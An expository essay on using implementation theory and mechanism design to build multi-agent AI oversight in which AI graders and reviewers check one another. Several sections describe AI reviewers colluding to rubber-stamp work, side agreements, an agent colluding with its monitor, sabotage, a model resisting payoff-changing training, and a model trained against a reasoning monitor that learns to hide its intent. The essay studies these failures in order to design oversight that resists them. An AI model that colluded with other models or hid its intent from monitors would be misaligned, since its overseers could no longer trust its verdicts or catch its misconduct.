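# Multiple Equilibria and Implementation in Multi-Agent AI Oversight

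## Oversight as a game with several possible outcomes

Multi-agent oversight uses AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. People use it because a growing share of that work is too long or too technical for a person to inspect in full. For example, one model writes a large change to a codebase, a second reviews it, and perhaps a third watches both for signs of misconduct. The person in charge then decides what to reward or release based on a verdict and a little evidence.

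In arrangements like this, each system's reward depends on what the others do, so the same rules can support more than one stable pattern of behaviour. The reviewers may read the code and report what they find, or they may approve everything, in which case no single reviewer would get a higher reward by starting to read. Implementation theory, a branch of economics that took shape in the 1970s, is the study of when a designer can choose rules that make only the wanted pattern stable. It is not yet known how far its results apply to AI systems.

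### The parts of the game

A component is one AI system with a role in an oversight scheme, such as worker, grader, monitor or debater. The mechanism is the set of rules that determines what each component may report or do, and what outcome and rewards follow. Components usually have private information, such as a grader's own reading of an answer or a worker's evidence that it cut a corner.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) contains a small, fully specified example. At each step of a task, the AI chooses between "play" (act alone) and "ask" (defer), while the human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The reward is 30 for full success, 27 for a verified safe exit, and 6 for a halted task. In one experiment, a 30.5-billion-parameter language model played both the AI and the human, answering each prompt with one word naming its choice.

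The designer's goal is separate from these rewards. A social choice function, f, specifies the outcome the designer wants in each state of the world. In code review, the states might be "the patch is sound" and "the patch has a flaw", and f maps the first to merging and the second to rejecting. The designer cannot apply f directly because she does not observe the state. The components have some of the evidence she lacks, and the mechanism has to get them to reveal it.

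A strategy is a rule that takes a component from what it knows to what it reports or does. Write sᵢ for component i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for i's payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no single component gains by changing its own strategy alone:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every component i and every alternative sᵢ′.

When components have private information, the corresponding concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. For every observation a component might make, its report must maximize its expected payoff, given that observation and what it therefore expects of the others. Both definitions cover only deviations by one component at a time, so two components could still gain by changing together.

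A mechanism partially implements f if at least one of its equilibria gives the intended outcome in every state. It fully implements f if it has at least one equilibrium and every equilibrium gives the intended outcome in every state. An equilibrium that gives any other outcome is called an unwanted equilibrium. Some f cannot be fully implemented. The best-known requirement is Maskin monotonicity, which concerns how components' preferences must change when the intended outcome changes.

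### Two graders who earn by agreeing

Suppose two graders judge whether answers are correct, and half of the answers are correct. For each answer, each grader privately receives a signal, "looks right" or "looks wrong", that matches the truth 80% of the time, and the two graders err independently. The designer has no answer key, so she gives each grader a reward of 1 when their verdicts match and 0 when they differ, hoping that each will report its signal.

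Honesty is an equilibrium. When a grader sees "looks wrong", its partner has seen the same signal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the grader expects the partner to be honest, rejecting therefore earns 0.68 on average and approving earns 0.32. After "looks right", approving earns 0.68 and rejecting earns 0.32.

"Always approve" is an equilibrium too, and it pays better. If the partner approves whatever it sees, approving earns 1 and rejecting earns 0, so the signal has no bearing on the best verdict. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, meaning one in which reports do not depend on what the components know. There are exactly four equilibria in which neither grader randomises:

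| What both graders do | Average pay for each | How often an agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 0.68 | 94% |
| Always approve | 1 | 50% |
| Always reject | 1 | 50% |
| Report the opposite of the signal | 0.68 | 6% |

Honesty counts as stable because a grader with an honest partner lowers its own reward from 0.68 to 0.5 by switching to constant approval. But modest doubt about the partner can undo it. If a grader is unsure whether its partner is honest or approves everything, then after seeing "looks wrong" it does better to approve once the chance of a rubber-stamping partner exceeds about 26%. A grader already in constant approval would need the chance of an honest partner to exceed about 74% before switching back. The useless equilibrium, in which both graders approve everything, therefore tolerates far more doubt about the partner, and it also gives a higher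 reward.

The same problem can also arise when agents choose actions on a continuous scale instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) remark in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that two such agents, if penalised for disagreeing, "might simply choose the same fixed action".

### What the revelation principle guarantees

Mechanism designers usually search only among direct mechanisms, in which each component reports its private information. The revelation principle justifies this restriction, and its proof is short. Given any mechanism and any one of its equilibria, we can build a second mechanism in which each component reports its information to a mediator, which then plays the component's old equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Honest reports reproduce the old outcome. Honesty is also an equilibrium, because lying to the mediator has the same effect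 as acting, in the old mechanism, like a component with different information. The component could already have done that in the old mechanism and would not have gained from it.

AI agents complicate the revelation principle in two ways, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris extend it to cover both. First, the agents act as well as report, so a direct mechanism has to make both honesty and obedience optimal. It must also deter the double deviation in which an agent understates its abilities and then disobeys the mechanism's recommendation. Second, agents can lie in only one direction, because a capable model can fail an evaluation on purpose but a weak model cannot pass one beyond its abilities. To handle this, they assume that if one type of agent can imitate another, it can send every message the other could send. Any lie that is possible in the direct mechanism was then also possible in the original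 one, so the proof still holds, for one agent and for several.

The guarantee covers only the equilibrium that the construction copied. The direct mechanism may have others, including some that the original mechanism lacked. To see how, we can add a third button to the two graders' game, "bet on approval", which gives a grader 1.1 if its partner approves and −10 if its partner rejects. Constant approval is no longer an equilibrium, because either grader would do better by pressing the new button. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because an honest partner rejects often enough that the bet loses on average (about 2.5 after "looks right"). If we then apply the revelation principle to the honest equilibrium, the direct mechanism leaves out the third button, because nobody presses it in that equilibrium. This brings back the two-button game, in which constant approval is an equilibrium.

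The button shows that messages nobody sends in the intended equilibrium can prevent an unwanted one from forming. A designer who considers only direct mechanisms rules out such messages from the start. The button does not solve the problem, however, because "always reject" remains an equilibrium.

### Two standards in recent work

Researchers applying this theory to AI have set different targets. Bergemann and colleagues aim for partial implementation in their general theory. Their designer picks the best outcome that some incentive-compatible direct mechanism supports as an equilibrium. They call robust full implementation important but leave it to future work, and they suggest that full implementation could deter collusion among agents. However, one of their worked examples, with two agents under linked rewards, does have a unique equilibrium.

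Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, makes the same choice for relationships that run over many periods, where a report can change an agent's later permissions. He uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to remain optimal at every later point, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. He proves a revelation principle for several agents in this setting and states that an outcome needs only one equilibrium to support it.

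*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter test to a protocol in which two AI systems debate a question and human judgement settles the reward. It defines the protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The results concern Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds optimally. This matters because the strength of a claim about "every equilibrium" depends on how equilibrium is defined.

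The stricter test is more plausible for debate than for the graders because debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. The debaters therefore can't both gain by switching equilibria, as the graders would by moving from 0.68 to 1.

Partial implementation has a reasonable defence. The designer can tell the components which equilibrium she intends, and if each expects the others to comply, none has a reason to deviate. She may also be able to start training from models that already report honestly. For the two graders, I think this defence is weak, or at least incomplete, because the designer would be recommending the equilibrium that gives them 0.68 when they could get 1. She would also have to keep the probability each grader assigns to the other not complying below 26%.

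Collusion here means a joint departure from the intended behaviour that benefits the components and harms the designer. It often rests on a side agreement, an understanding outside the mechanism's rules about how each component will act. When an unwanted equilibrium exists, a side agreement to play it needs no enforcement, because once both graders expect constant approval, neither gains by breaking the deal. Full implementation prevents this by leaving no unwanted equilibrium to agree on. It offers less protection against components that can make binding agreements, since they could keep to a joint strategy that is not an equilibrium.

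### What a component's preferences could be

All of these results take payoffs as given, but it is not obvious what a language model's payoff is. The most literal reading is that it is the reward in training. Bergemann and colleagues offer this reading but add that developers first train a model to predict text and then modify it in several further rounds, so whatever goals emerge are opaque. A second reading is that the payoffs are those emergent goals, in which case the designer can only assign probabilities to what they might be.

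On a third reading, "preferences" is shorthand for describing a system's choices as if it were maximising some function, which an economist can do if the choices are consistent enough. This reading does not assume that the system has goals. In support of it, Bergemann and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard consistency tests, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that models' pairwise choices became more transitive with scale. Bergemann and colleagues also concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, in which case their results hold for a given prompt. Tian likewise allows "preferences" to mean either a behavioural objective induced by training or a summary of coherent observed choices.

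What the designer must worry about depends on whether the payoffs represent training rewards or emergent goals. Suppose one grader has developed a preference for approving that adds b to its payoff whenever it approves. After "looks wrong", honesty earns 0.68 and approval earns 0.32 + b, so honesty stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 0.36, while constant approval becomes more attractive. If the payoffs are training rewards, the designer knows b is zero because she wrote the rewards, but if they are emergent goals, she does not know this. She can outweigh b by raising the reward for agreement, though that raises the reward for constant approval in the same proportion.

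Some critics doubt that payoffs of any kind describe these systems. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward, and argues that trained agents do not, in general, aim at reward. A later note restricts this claim to model-free policy-gradient training, a family of methods that includes the widely used algorithm PPO. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly that a single utility scale may be unable to represent values that resist comparison, and that a rational agent, human or artificial, need not maximise expected utility.

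Bergemann and colleagues reply that the models are optimising for something, even if nobody knows what. I find their other reply more useful, which is that selection can produce strategic-looking behaviour with no understanding behind it. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the misconduct they miss survives. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intent while it continued to exploit the task.

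A 2026 LessWrong post, *alignment as equilibrium design*, uses the same idea. It acknowledges that a language model is a policy, a mapping from prompts to probable continuations, with no explicit utility function. It therefore uses "incentives" to mean the selection pressure that training applies to policies. The post describes a solver whose work is checked by an auditor, with penalties for both. Assuming the two do not collude, it treats the equilibrium as the model weights at which training settles. In coding experiments, the best version, which adjusted the penalties during training, reduced the solver's hallucinated solutions by roughly 32% compared with the strongest main baseline.

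I think this reply is sufficient for behaviour during training. The 26% threshold for the graders doesn't depend on a grader wanting or believing anything. If one grader approves regardless of the evidence in more than about 26% of cases and is otherwise honest, the other earns more by approving what looks wrong, and training will reinforce that. Behaviour after training is harder to address. A commenter on the post objected that the argument assumes a trustworthy process for checking answers, and that without one, everything depends on how a model generalises to cases nobody can check. The commenter also asked whether the solver's good performance would persist if training continued with the same rewards. The 32% figure cannot settle that, because it compares levels of performance and is not a test of stability.

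### Questions the theory leaves open

Several of these gaps appear in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project funded the paper by Bergemann and colleagues. The agenda's stated aim is to find incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. Its questions include how varied and how stable the equilibria are when an AI chooses what information to reveal, and whether a mechanism can improve that disclosure.

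It also asks which solution concepts suit AI systems. An AI may be able to make a commitment credible in a way that people rarely can, by showing another AI its code or chain of thought. Such commitments would let components sustain side agreements outside the set of equilibria. How to prevent collusion between an agent and its monitor is a separate item on the list.

Other items concern the model of the agent. A mechanism may fail because an AI has an action the designer never considered. AISI cites as an example a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that simple linear contracts are optimal when the principal does not know what the agent can do. His result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the principal, which is not a safe assumption for AI. The agenda also includes the question of whether limits on computation or other departures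 from perfect rationality would change the equilibria of debate. Training can also alter an AI's payoffs in response to what it does, a complication with few parallels in ordinary economics, and a model aware of this may act to avoid the change.

Many schemes rely on "independent" models, and AISI asks what precise definition of independence they need. The numbers in the two-grader example depend on the answer. If both graders are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, honest reporting earns 1, the same as constant approval, so the graders no longer gain by rubber-stamping. But an agreed verdict is then right only 80% of the time, down from 94%, because the second grader adds no information.

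## A panel of reviewers who all know the answer

Three AI reviewers have read the same patch, and each knows whether it is safe, but the designer doesn't. She can ship the patch, hold it back or send it to an outside audit. She wants to ship safe code and hold unsafe code, and because audits are expensive, she never wants one for its own sake. Economists call this a case of complete information, meaning that the reviewers have nothing to learn from one another and the designer only has to get them to reveal the answer. This is the simplest setting for full implementation, but whether she can achieve it still depends on what the reviewers want.

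Suppose they rank the three outcomes as follows, best first:

| Reviewer | If the code is safe | If the code is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Release reviewer | ship, audit, hold | audit, ship, hold |
| Security reviewer | audit, hold, ship | hold, audit, ship |
| Deadline reviewer | ship, hold, audit | ship, hold, audit |

A simple reward could produce the release reviewer's ranking. The reviewer earns 1 if the patch ships, 0.5 for an audit and 0 for a hold, but loses 3 if shipped code later causes an incident. If unsafe code causes an incident 30% of the time, shipping it is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, which is less than an audit and slightly more than a hold. The security reviewer disfavors shipping any code without an audit. It favors an audit if the code is safe, but prefers to hold unsafe code immediately. The deadline reviewer prefers to finish the job quickly, so it disfavors audits, which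 are slow.

Each of the three reviewers ranks shipping and holding the same way in both states. The release and deadline reviewers always prefer shipping, so a majority vote between the two options would ship everything. Only the audit's position in the rankings changes with the state, so the designer has to use that change.

### Maskin monotonicity

Write uᵢ(a, θ) for reviewer i's payoff from outcome a in state θ. A social choice function f is Maskin monotonic if, whenever f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), there is some reviewer i and some outcome b such that

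uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(f(θ), θ′).

In words, if the designer stops wanting an outcome when the state changes, then some reviewer must have come to prefer another outcome to it. In a paper he circulated in 1977, the economist Eric Maskin showed that no mechanism can fully implement f in Nash equilibrium unless f has this property.

The panel passes the test. When the state changes from safe to unsafe, the designer no longer wants to ship, and the release reviewer now prefers an audit to shipping. When the state changes from unsafe to safe, the designer no longer wants to hold, and the security reviewer now prefers an audit to holding.

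Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) prove the theorem in a few lines in *Implementation Theory*. Suppose a mechanism fully implements f. In state θ it then has an equilibrium, m, whose outcome is a = f(θ). Because m is an equilibrium, each reviewer ranks a at least as high as every outcome it could reach by changing only its own message. Now suppose the state changes to θ′ and each reviewer still ranks a at least as high as those outcomes. No reviewer gains by changing its message, so m is still an equilibrium with outcome a. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in θ′ to give f(θ′), so f(θ′) must be a.

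The proof assumes nothing about the rules. It covers votes, secret ballots, bets between reviewers and questionnaires of any length.

### Reviewers whose preferences ignore the truth

Suppose instead that all three reviewers rank ship first, audit second and hold last, whether or not the code is safe. Any messages that form an equilibrium when the code is safe also form one when it is unsafe. A mechanism that ships safe code in equilibrium therefore also has an equilibrium that ships unsafe code, so no mechanism can fully implement "ship only if safe". Adding more reviewers of the same kind or using a stricter definition of equilibrium doesn't help, because the reviewers face exactly the same game in both states. Maskin and Sjostrom make the general point that no refinement of Nash equilibrium can implement an f that changes with the state when nobody's preferences do.

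The same problem arises when reviewers care only about their reward and the designer computes it solely from their reports and her decision. They value the outcome "the patch ships and each reviewer earns 1" equally whether or not the patch is safe. The reward has to depend also on some other evidence of the truth, such as an incident after release or a spot check by a person. The penalty of 3 did this for the release reviewer.

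Uncertainty about what the reviewers want makes this harder. The designer may think that training probably produced the panel in the table but might have produced three reviewers who always want to ship. A state must then specify the reviewers' preferences as well as whether the code is safe. Three reviewers who always want to ship have the same preferences whether the code is safe or unsafe, so f fails the test. She can still hope for a mechanism that works whenever the panel is the one she expects, but that is a weaker guarantee.

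Nash equilibrium assumes that each reviewer predicts the others correctly. Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* drops this assumption and requires only that each strategy be a best reply to some belief about players who reason in the same way. If every player always has some outcome that it likes less than the intended one, a variant of Maskin's condition is necessary and sufficient. Otherwise the designer also has to disregard, in each state, any player for whom the intended outcome is the worst, because no worse outcome is available as a threat. In the original panel, that player is the security reviewer when the code is safe and the release reviewer when it is unsafe.

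### Maskin's mechanism, rule by rule

Monotonicity is necessary but not quite sufficient. Maskin showed that with at least three players, monotonicity and a condition called no veto power together guarantee that some mechanism fully implements f. No veto power means that if all the reviewers, except possibly one, rank an outcome first, f must choose it. The panel in the table also satisfies this condition. When the code is safe, the release and deadline reviewers both rank ship first, which is what the designer wants. When it is unsafe, all three reviewers have different favourites, so the condition doesn't apply.

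The no-veto-power condition is not always necessary. Suppose the designer raises the incident penalty from 3 to 4. Shipping unsafe code is then worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to the release reviewer, less than a hold. The designer can let that reviewer alone choose between ship and hold, and it will choose as she wishes even if the other two always rank ship first. The panel is useful only when no single reviewer's preferences follow the truth this closely.

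Maskin's proof constructs the mechanism explicitly. In a version suited to the panel, each reviewer simultaneously submits a claim, which pairs an outcome with a state, and an integer from 1 to 3. The claims "ship, safe" and "hold, unsafe" match the designer's goal. The other four, such as "audit, safe" or "ship, unsafe", are mismatched.

**Unanimity.** If all three reviewers submit the same matching claim, the designer carries out the outcome it names. This rule produces the intended equilibrium, in which everyone tells the truth, but on its own it would also let all three claim "ship, safe" about unsafe code.

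If exactly two reviewers submit the same claim, the third is a dissenter. The designer picks the outcome the dissenter named if the dissenter would rank it no higher than the other two's outcome, supposing those two were telling the truth. Otherwise, the designer follows the other two. A reviewer therefore gains nothing by dissenting when the other two are honest.

Monotonicity lets a reviewer break a false consensus. Suppose the code is unsafe and all three reviewers claim "ship, safe". The release reviewer can dissent and name an audit. The rule grants it because this reviewer would prefer shipping to an audit if the code were safe. Since the code is unsafe, the reviewer is better off with the audit. If all three instead claim "hold, unsafe" about safe code, the security reviewer can obtain an audit in the same way. A truthful consensus survives. When the code is safe and all three claim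 "ship, safe", the security reviewer would like an audit, but the rule refuses because this reviewer prefers an audit to shipping even when the code is safe.

**The integer game.** In every other case, the designer adds the three integers and divides the sum by 3. The remainder determines which reviewer's named outcome she carries out. Each reviewer has an integer that would get its outcome chosen, whatever the other two have written.

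The integer game removes the equilibria that the dissent rule leaves. Suppose the code is unsafe, the release and deadline reviewers claim "ship, safe", and the security reviewer dissents with "hold, unsafe". The dissent rule rejects the hold, because the security reviewer would prefer it to shipping even if the code were safe. But the release reviewer, whose favourite outcome is an audit, can switch to "audit, unsafe". All three claims then differ, which triggers the integer game, and the release reviewer can choose the integer that wins it. In general, either of the two reviewers who agree can trigger the integer game and get its favourite outcome, so an equilibrium with one dissenter requires that both already have their favourite. The no-veto-power condition then ensures that this is the outcome the designer wants. An equilibrium within the integer game would require all three reviewers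 to get their favourite at once, which never happens on this panel.

The release and deadline reviewers could still gain from a binding side agreement to keep claiming "ship, safe".

The mechanism also works only if the designer keeps her word. When the release reviewer dissents from "ship, safe" and asks for an audit, it reveals that the code is unsafe, because it would not want the audit otherwise. Once the designer knows this, she would rather hold the patch than pay for the audit. If the release reviewer expects her to do that, it stays silent, because it prefers shipping to a hold, and the unsafe code ships. Maskin and Sjostrom discuss the general problem that a designer may prefer to abandon the mechanism after an objection. An automated pipeline that carries out the stated rule without consulting her would help.

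### Why two reviewers are harder than three

If two of three reviewers agree, the designer can identify the dissenter. When there are only two reviewers and they disagree, she can't tell which one is lying, so she needs an outcome that would deter either one.

Suppose there is no deadline reviewer, and the release reviewer says "safe" while the security reviewer says "unsafe". If the code is unsafe, the release reviewer is lying. Honesty would have led to a hold, so lying must not get it an outcome it prefers to a hold. A hold is already its worst outcome, so the outcome must be a hold. If the code is safe, the security reviewer is lying, and by the same reasoning the outcome must be shipping, which is that reviewer's worst outcome. No single outcome meets both requirements. The argument applies to any mechanism, because one reviewer can always send its message from the "safe" equilibrium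 while the other sends its message from the "unsafe" one.

Adding a third reviewer solves this, even though the deadline reviewer doesn't care about safety at all. Adding a fourth outcome that both original reviewers dislike enough, such as holding the patch and docking both their rewards, also works. Maskin and Sjostrom note that such an outcome exists in most economic settings. Without either addition, the designer is unlikely to succeed. If the two reviewers might have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and she never wants an outcome when both strictly prefer another, she can fully implement her goal only by making one of them a dictator.

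### A laboratory test

*An experiment on Nash implementation* (Cabrales, Charness and Corchón, 2003) tested a modified version of Maskin's mechanism on human subjects. Groups reached the desired outcome in a large majority of cases, although the mechanism looks too intricate for anyone to play as intended. Each group had three people, who did not play together repeatedly, and there were three possible outcomes, three states and three integers to choose from.

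Cabrales and colleagues then added a fine for a dissident, and performance improved further. The fine helped because under the original rules, when everyone else tells the truth, a reviewer who dissents and is refused loses nothing. Honesty is then only one of several equally good replies, and the fine makes it strictly better. In the AI panel, such a fine would have to be smaller than the gain from a justified objection, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the release reviewer facing a false "ship, safe".

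This is encouraging evidence that players can follow such rules, but the players were people in a small, stylised game. Language models may respond differently, especially after thousands of rounds of training on the same mechanism.

### Integer games and their finite replacement

The integer game works by leaving the players no stable choice, and the economist Matthew Jackson criticised the theory in 1992 for relying on it. The proof above also considered only pure strategies, in which each reviewer picks one message with certainty. If reviewers can randomise, the panel does have an unwanted equilibrium.

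Suppose the code is unsafe. The release reviewer submits "audit, unsafe", the security reviewer "hold, safe" and the deadline reviewer "ship, unsafe". All three claims are mismatched, so the integer game applies, and each reviewer picks its integer at random with equal probabilities. A reviewer can't gain by changing its integer, because the other two integers already make every remainder equally likely. It can't gain by changing its claim either, because it can't create a pair of identical matching claims and is already naming its favourite. No reviewer therefore has a reason to change its submission, and the unsafe code ships one time in three.

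Maskin later repaired this by letting reviewers name any positive integer, with the highest winning. A reviewer can then always name a higher number than the others are likely to choose, so the random equilibrium disappears. Dissenters in this version also submit a plan for what they would request under each possible consensus. But the repair works only if there is no largest number. Any real system limits what a model can output, and under such a limit, everyone naming the largest allowed number is an equilibrium. The tie-breaking rule then decides the outcome, so unsafe code always ships if ties go to the deadline reviewer.

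Jackson constructed an example with two players, four outcomes and two states in which f is Maskin monotonic, yet every finite mechanism that implements f in pure strategies also has a bad equilibrium in mixed strategies.

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem disappears if the designer can use lotteries and can add to or subtract from each player's reward. A finite mechanism can then fully implement f, even counting mixed-strategy equilibria, if and only if f is Maskin monotonic. The result holds for two or more players and does not require the no-veto-power condition.

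In their mechanism, each reviewer reports its own preferences and, separately, everybody's preferences, which amounts to naming the state. The mechanism then draws two reviewers at random, treats the state named by one as a claim, and checks whether the other's report of its own preferences is grounds for a challenge. There are grounds if, with those preferences, the challenger would want some outcome that it would not want if the claim were true. For the release reviewer facing the claim "safe", that outcome is the audit.

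If the two named the same state and there is no challenge, the designer carries out f for that state. If they named different states or there is a challenge, she usually carries out the outcome that the challenge scheme prescribes. With a small probability, she instead runs a lottery that depends on what the two reviewers said about their own preferences. Chen and colleagues design these lotteries so that each reviewer does strictly better by describing itself truthfully. They also make every lottery worse for everyone than the ordinary outcomes, so nobody wants to trigger one for its own sake. (A third case covers reports of preferences that do not fit any possible state, and leads straight to a lottery.)

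Finally, if two reviewers disagree about the preferences of one of them, each can be fined an amount larger than anything at stake in the decision. A reviewer whose report of a colleague's preferences matches the colleague's own report receives that amount instead.

Chen and colleagues prove in three steps that only good equilibria remain. A reviewer's report about itself matters only when there is a disagreement or a challenge, and the lotteries then make truth strictly best. So a reviewer who ever lies about itself in equilibrium must be certain that neither will occur. Next, if a reviewer always describes itself truthfully, the fines make everyone else describe it truthfully too. Together, these two facts imply that all the reviewers name the same state. The last step shows that nobody challenges that state. A challenge would make all the self-descriptions truthful, so the named state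 would be the true one, which there are never grounds for challenging. The outcome must also be right, because if the named state called for the wrong one, monotonicity would give some reviewer grounds for a challenge and a reason to make it.

Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. With three or more players, the fines can be as small as the designer likes if f is monotonic even without payments. The panel meets this condition because the audit creates the needed changes in preference. If the reviewers are nearly certain of the state, the equilibrium outcomes stay close to the intended ones.

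The main assumption is that each player values rewards and outcomes on one additive scale. This is natural for training rewards, but if a reviewer has emergent goals, the designer doesn't know how large a fine would have to be, or whether the reviewer cares about fines at all.

Even if all of a mechanism's equilibria are good, trained reviewers may also fail to reach any of them. Maskin and Sjostrom report mixed findings on whether players who adjust step by step reach equilibrium. In mechanisms that rely on players discarding weakly dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse), evolutionary dynamics can settle on the wrong Nash equilibrium. Training is more like this process than like the reasoning of a fully rational player, so this finding is a reason not to choose a mechanism on its equilibria alone.

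### Reviewers who know different things

The panel's three reviewers all knew the answer, whereas the two graders in the earlier example each had only a private signal that was right 80% of the time. A grader can misreport a private signal without anyone being able to show it, so the designer needs incentive compatibility. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) explains that if someone would gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest, the intended outcome can't be relied on. The panel avoids this difficulty because two reviewers with the same information will contradict a lone liar.

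Full implementation also requires Bayesian monotonicity, the counterpart of Maskin's condition. Define a deception as a rule by which each component acts as though its information were something other than it is. If a deception would produce outcomes the designer does not want, some component must have an alternative available, which maps the others' reports to outcomes, with two properties:

- If everyone else is honest, the component never gains from the alternative, whatever it knows.
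- If everyone follows the deception, the component strictly gains from it, for at least one thing it might know.

The "bet on approval" button from the graders' game was such an alternative, and a matching "bet on rejection" button could break the equilibrium in which both graders always reject.

No button can break the equilibrium in which both graders report the opposite of what they see. Half of the answers are correct and both kinds of error are equally likely, so swapping the labels leaves the probabilities unchanged. A grader who sees "looks right" and expects the partner to invert their report has the same beliefs about that report as a grader who sees "looks wrong" and expects an honest partner. Any bet that earns a reward in the first case also earns one in the second, which violates the first property. Bayesian monotonicity therefore fails, so rewards based only on the reports cannot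 achieve full implementation.

The failure depends on the exact symmetry. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct. A grader who sees "looks wrong" and expects an honest partner puts the chance of the partner rejecting at 64%, while a grader who sees "looks right" and expects an inverted partner puts it at 71%. The designer can then add a button that pays 1.5 if the partner rejects and −1 if it approves. Pressing it earns at most 0.59 against an honest partner, less than the 0.64 from honest reporting, but it earns 0.79 against an inverted partner, more than the 0.71 from going along with the inversion. The designer can therefore exploit a known imbalance in the answers, though if the imbalance is small, she has little room for error in estimating the graders' accuracy.

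Maskin and Sjostrom say that Bayesian monotonicity is usually a very weak condition when payments and lotteries are available. In economic settings with at least three players, it is sufficient for implementation together with incentive compatibility and a technical condition called closure.

### Ways round monotonicity

A designer whose goal fails Maskin's test can change the solution concept, for instance by having the components move in stages. She can also relax the goal, or rely on a feature of the components or their evidence that the basic model leaves out.

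Virtual implementation requires only that the designer get her intended outcome with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen, and separately Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that this nearly removes the need for monotonicity. Maskin and Sjostrom prove a version for three or more players who maximise expected utility, none of whom is indifferent among all the outcomes. The designer can then virtually implement any f, provided that whenever f differs between two states, at least one player's preferences over lotteries also differ between them.

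In one example, three reviewers always rank shipping first, auditing second and holding last, so exact implementation is impossible. The release reviewer values shipping at 1 and holding at 0 whether or not the code is safe, but values an audit at 0.5 if the code is safe and at 0.8 if it is unsafe. The designer settles for an approximate goal. If the code is safe, she ships with probability 98% and audits or holds with probability 1% each. If it is unsafe, she holds with probability 98% and ships or audits with probability 1% each.

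Suppose everyone falsely claims that the code is safe. The designer lets the release reviewer dissent in favour of a different lottery, with a 97% chance of shipping the code and a 3% chance of auditing it. If the code were safe, both lotteries would be worth 0.985 to the reviewer, so it would have no reason to dissent. Because the code is unsafe, the new lottery is worth 0.994 to the reviewer and the old one 0.988, so it dissents and ends the false consensus.

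The gain is only 0.006, and it shrinks in proportion as the designer makes errors rarer. She must also be willing, 1% of the time, to ship code that she has just learned is unsafe. Virtual implementation still needs the reviewer's valuations to change with the state, but a much smaller change is enough. Serrano reports that with private information, incentive compatibility alone is almost always enough for approximate implementation.

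Abreu and Matsushima later achieved virtual implementation without integer games by having players repeatedly eliminate strategies that are strictly worse than others. A related mechanism of theirs uses small fines to reach the exact outcome, but it can require many rounds of elimination, and a model that reasons only a few steps ahead might not complete them.

Matsushima, and separately Bhaskar Dutta and Sen, studied players with a slight preference for honesty, who tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. These players would still lie to get an outcome they prefer, but their preference for honesty can be enough to break a false consensus.

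Suppose the three reviewers have fixed rankings, and one always prefers to ship, one to hold and one to audit. Because their rankings don't depend on the truth, a rule that does depend on it fails monotonicity. The designer follows any two reviewers who submit the same matching claim, and uses the integer game otherwise. If all three falsely claim "ship, safe", a slightly honest reviewer can switch to the truth without changing the outcome. At least one of the other two is then not getting its favourite, and that reviewer triggers the integer game, which has no stable outcome in pure strategies. A truthful consensus is stable because no reviewer can change the outcome alone. One slightly honest reviewer is enough, and the designer does not need to know which one it is.

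The method fails if all the reviewers favour the same outcome. Suppose that all three always want to ship and all three are slightly honest. Among the combinations of messages that lead to shipping, take one with as many truthful messages as possible. No reviewer wants to change the outcome, and no untruthful reviewer can switch to the truth without changing it, because the combination already has the most truthful messages possible. The combination is therefore an equilibrium under any mechanism, even when the code is unsafe. Adding a reward that each reviewer wants more of for itself solves the problem, because the reviewers then no longer agree on which outcome is best.

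Developers train language models to be truthful, so a slight preference for telling the truth may be one of the easier conditions to meet. But the preference has to apply to the particular question the reviewers are asked, and it has to persist through training that sometimes rewards lying.

**Hard evidence.** The proof of Maskin's theorem assumes that each reviewer can send the same messages in every state. This fails when reviewers can present evidence, because a reviewer can attach a test that exposes a flaw only if there is a flaw. Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* replaces Maskin's condition with a weaker one, evidence-monotonicity, which accounts for differences between states in the evidence players can produce. It is necessary for implementation, and in economic settings it is also sufficient. Their model covers evidence that is impossible to produce in some states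 and evidence that is only harder to produce in some states than in others. A small preference for honesty is a special case, and they show that every social choice function then satisfies their condition. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman have also studied implementation when players can prove some of what they know.

Evidence allows a simple mechanism for the panel that always wants to ship. Suppose each reviewer values shipping at 1 and holding at 0. The designer holds the patch if anyone attaches a valid failing test and ships it otherwise, and she pays 1.1 to each reviewer who attaches one. If the code is unsafe, attaching a test earns 1.1 and staying silent earns at most 1, whatever the others do. If the code is safe, no valid failing test exists, so the patch ships. Every equilibrium gives the intended outcome, even though no reviewer's preference between shipping and holding depends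 on whether the code is safe.

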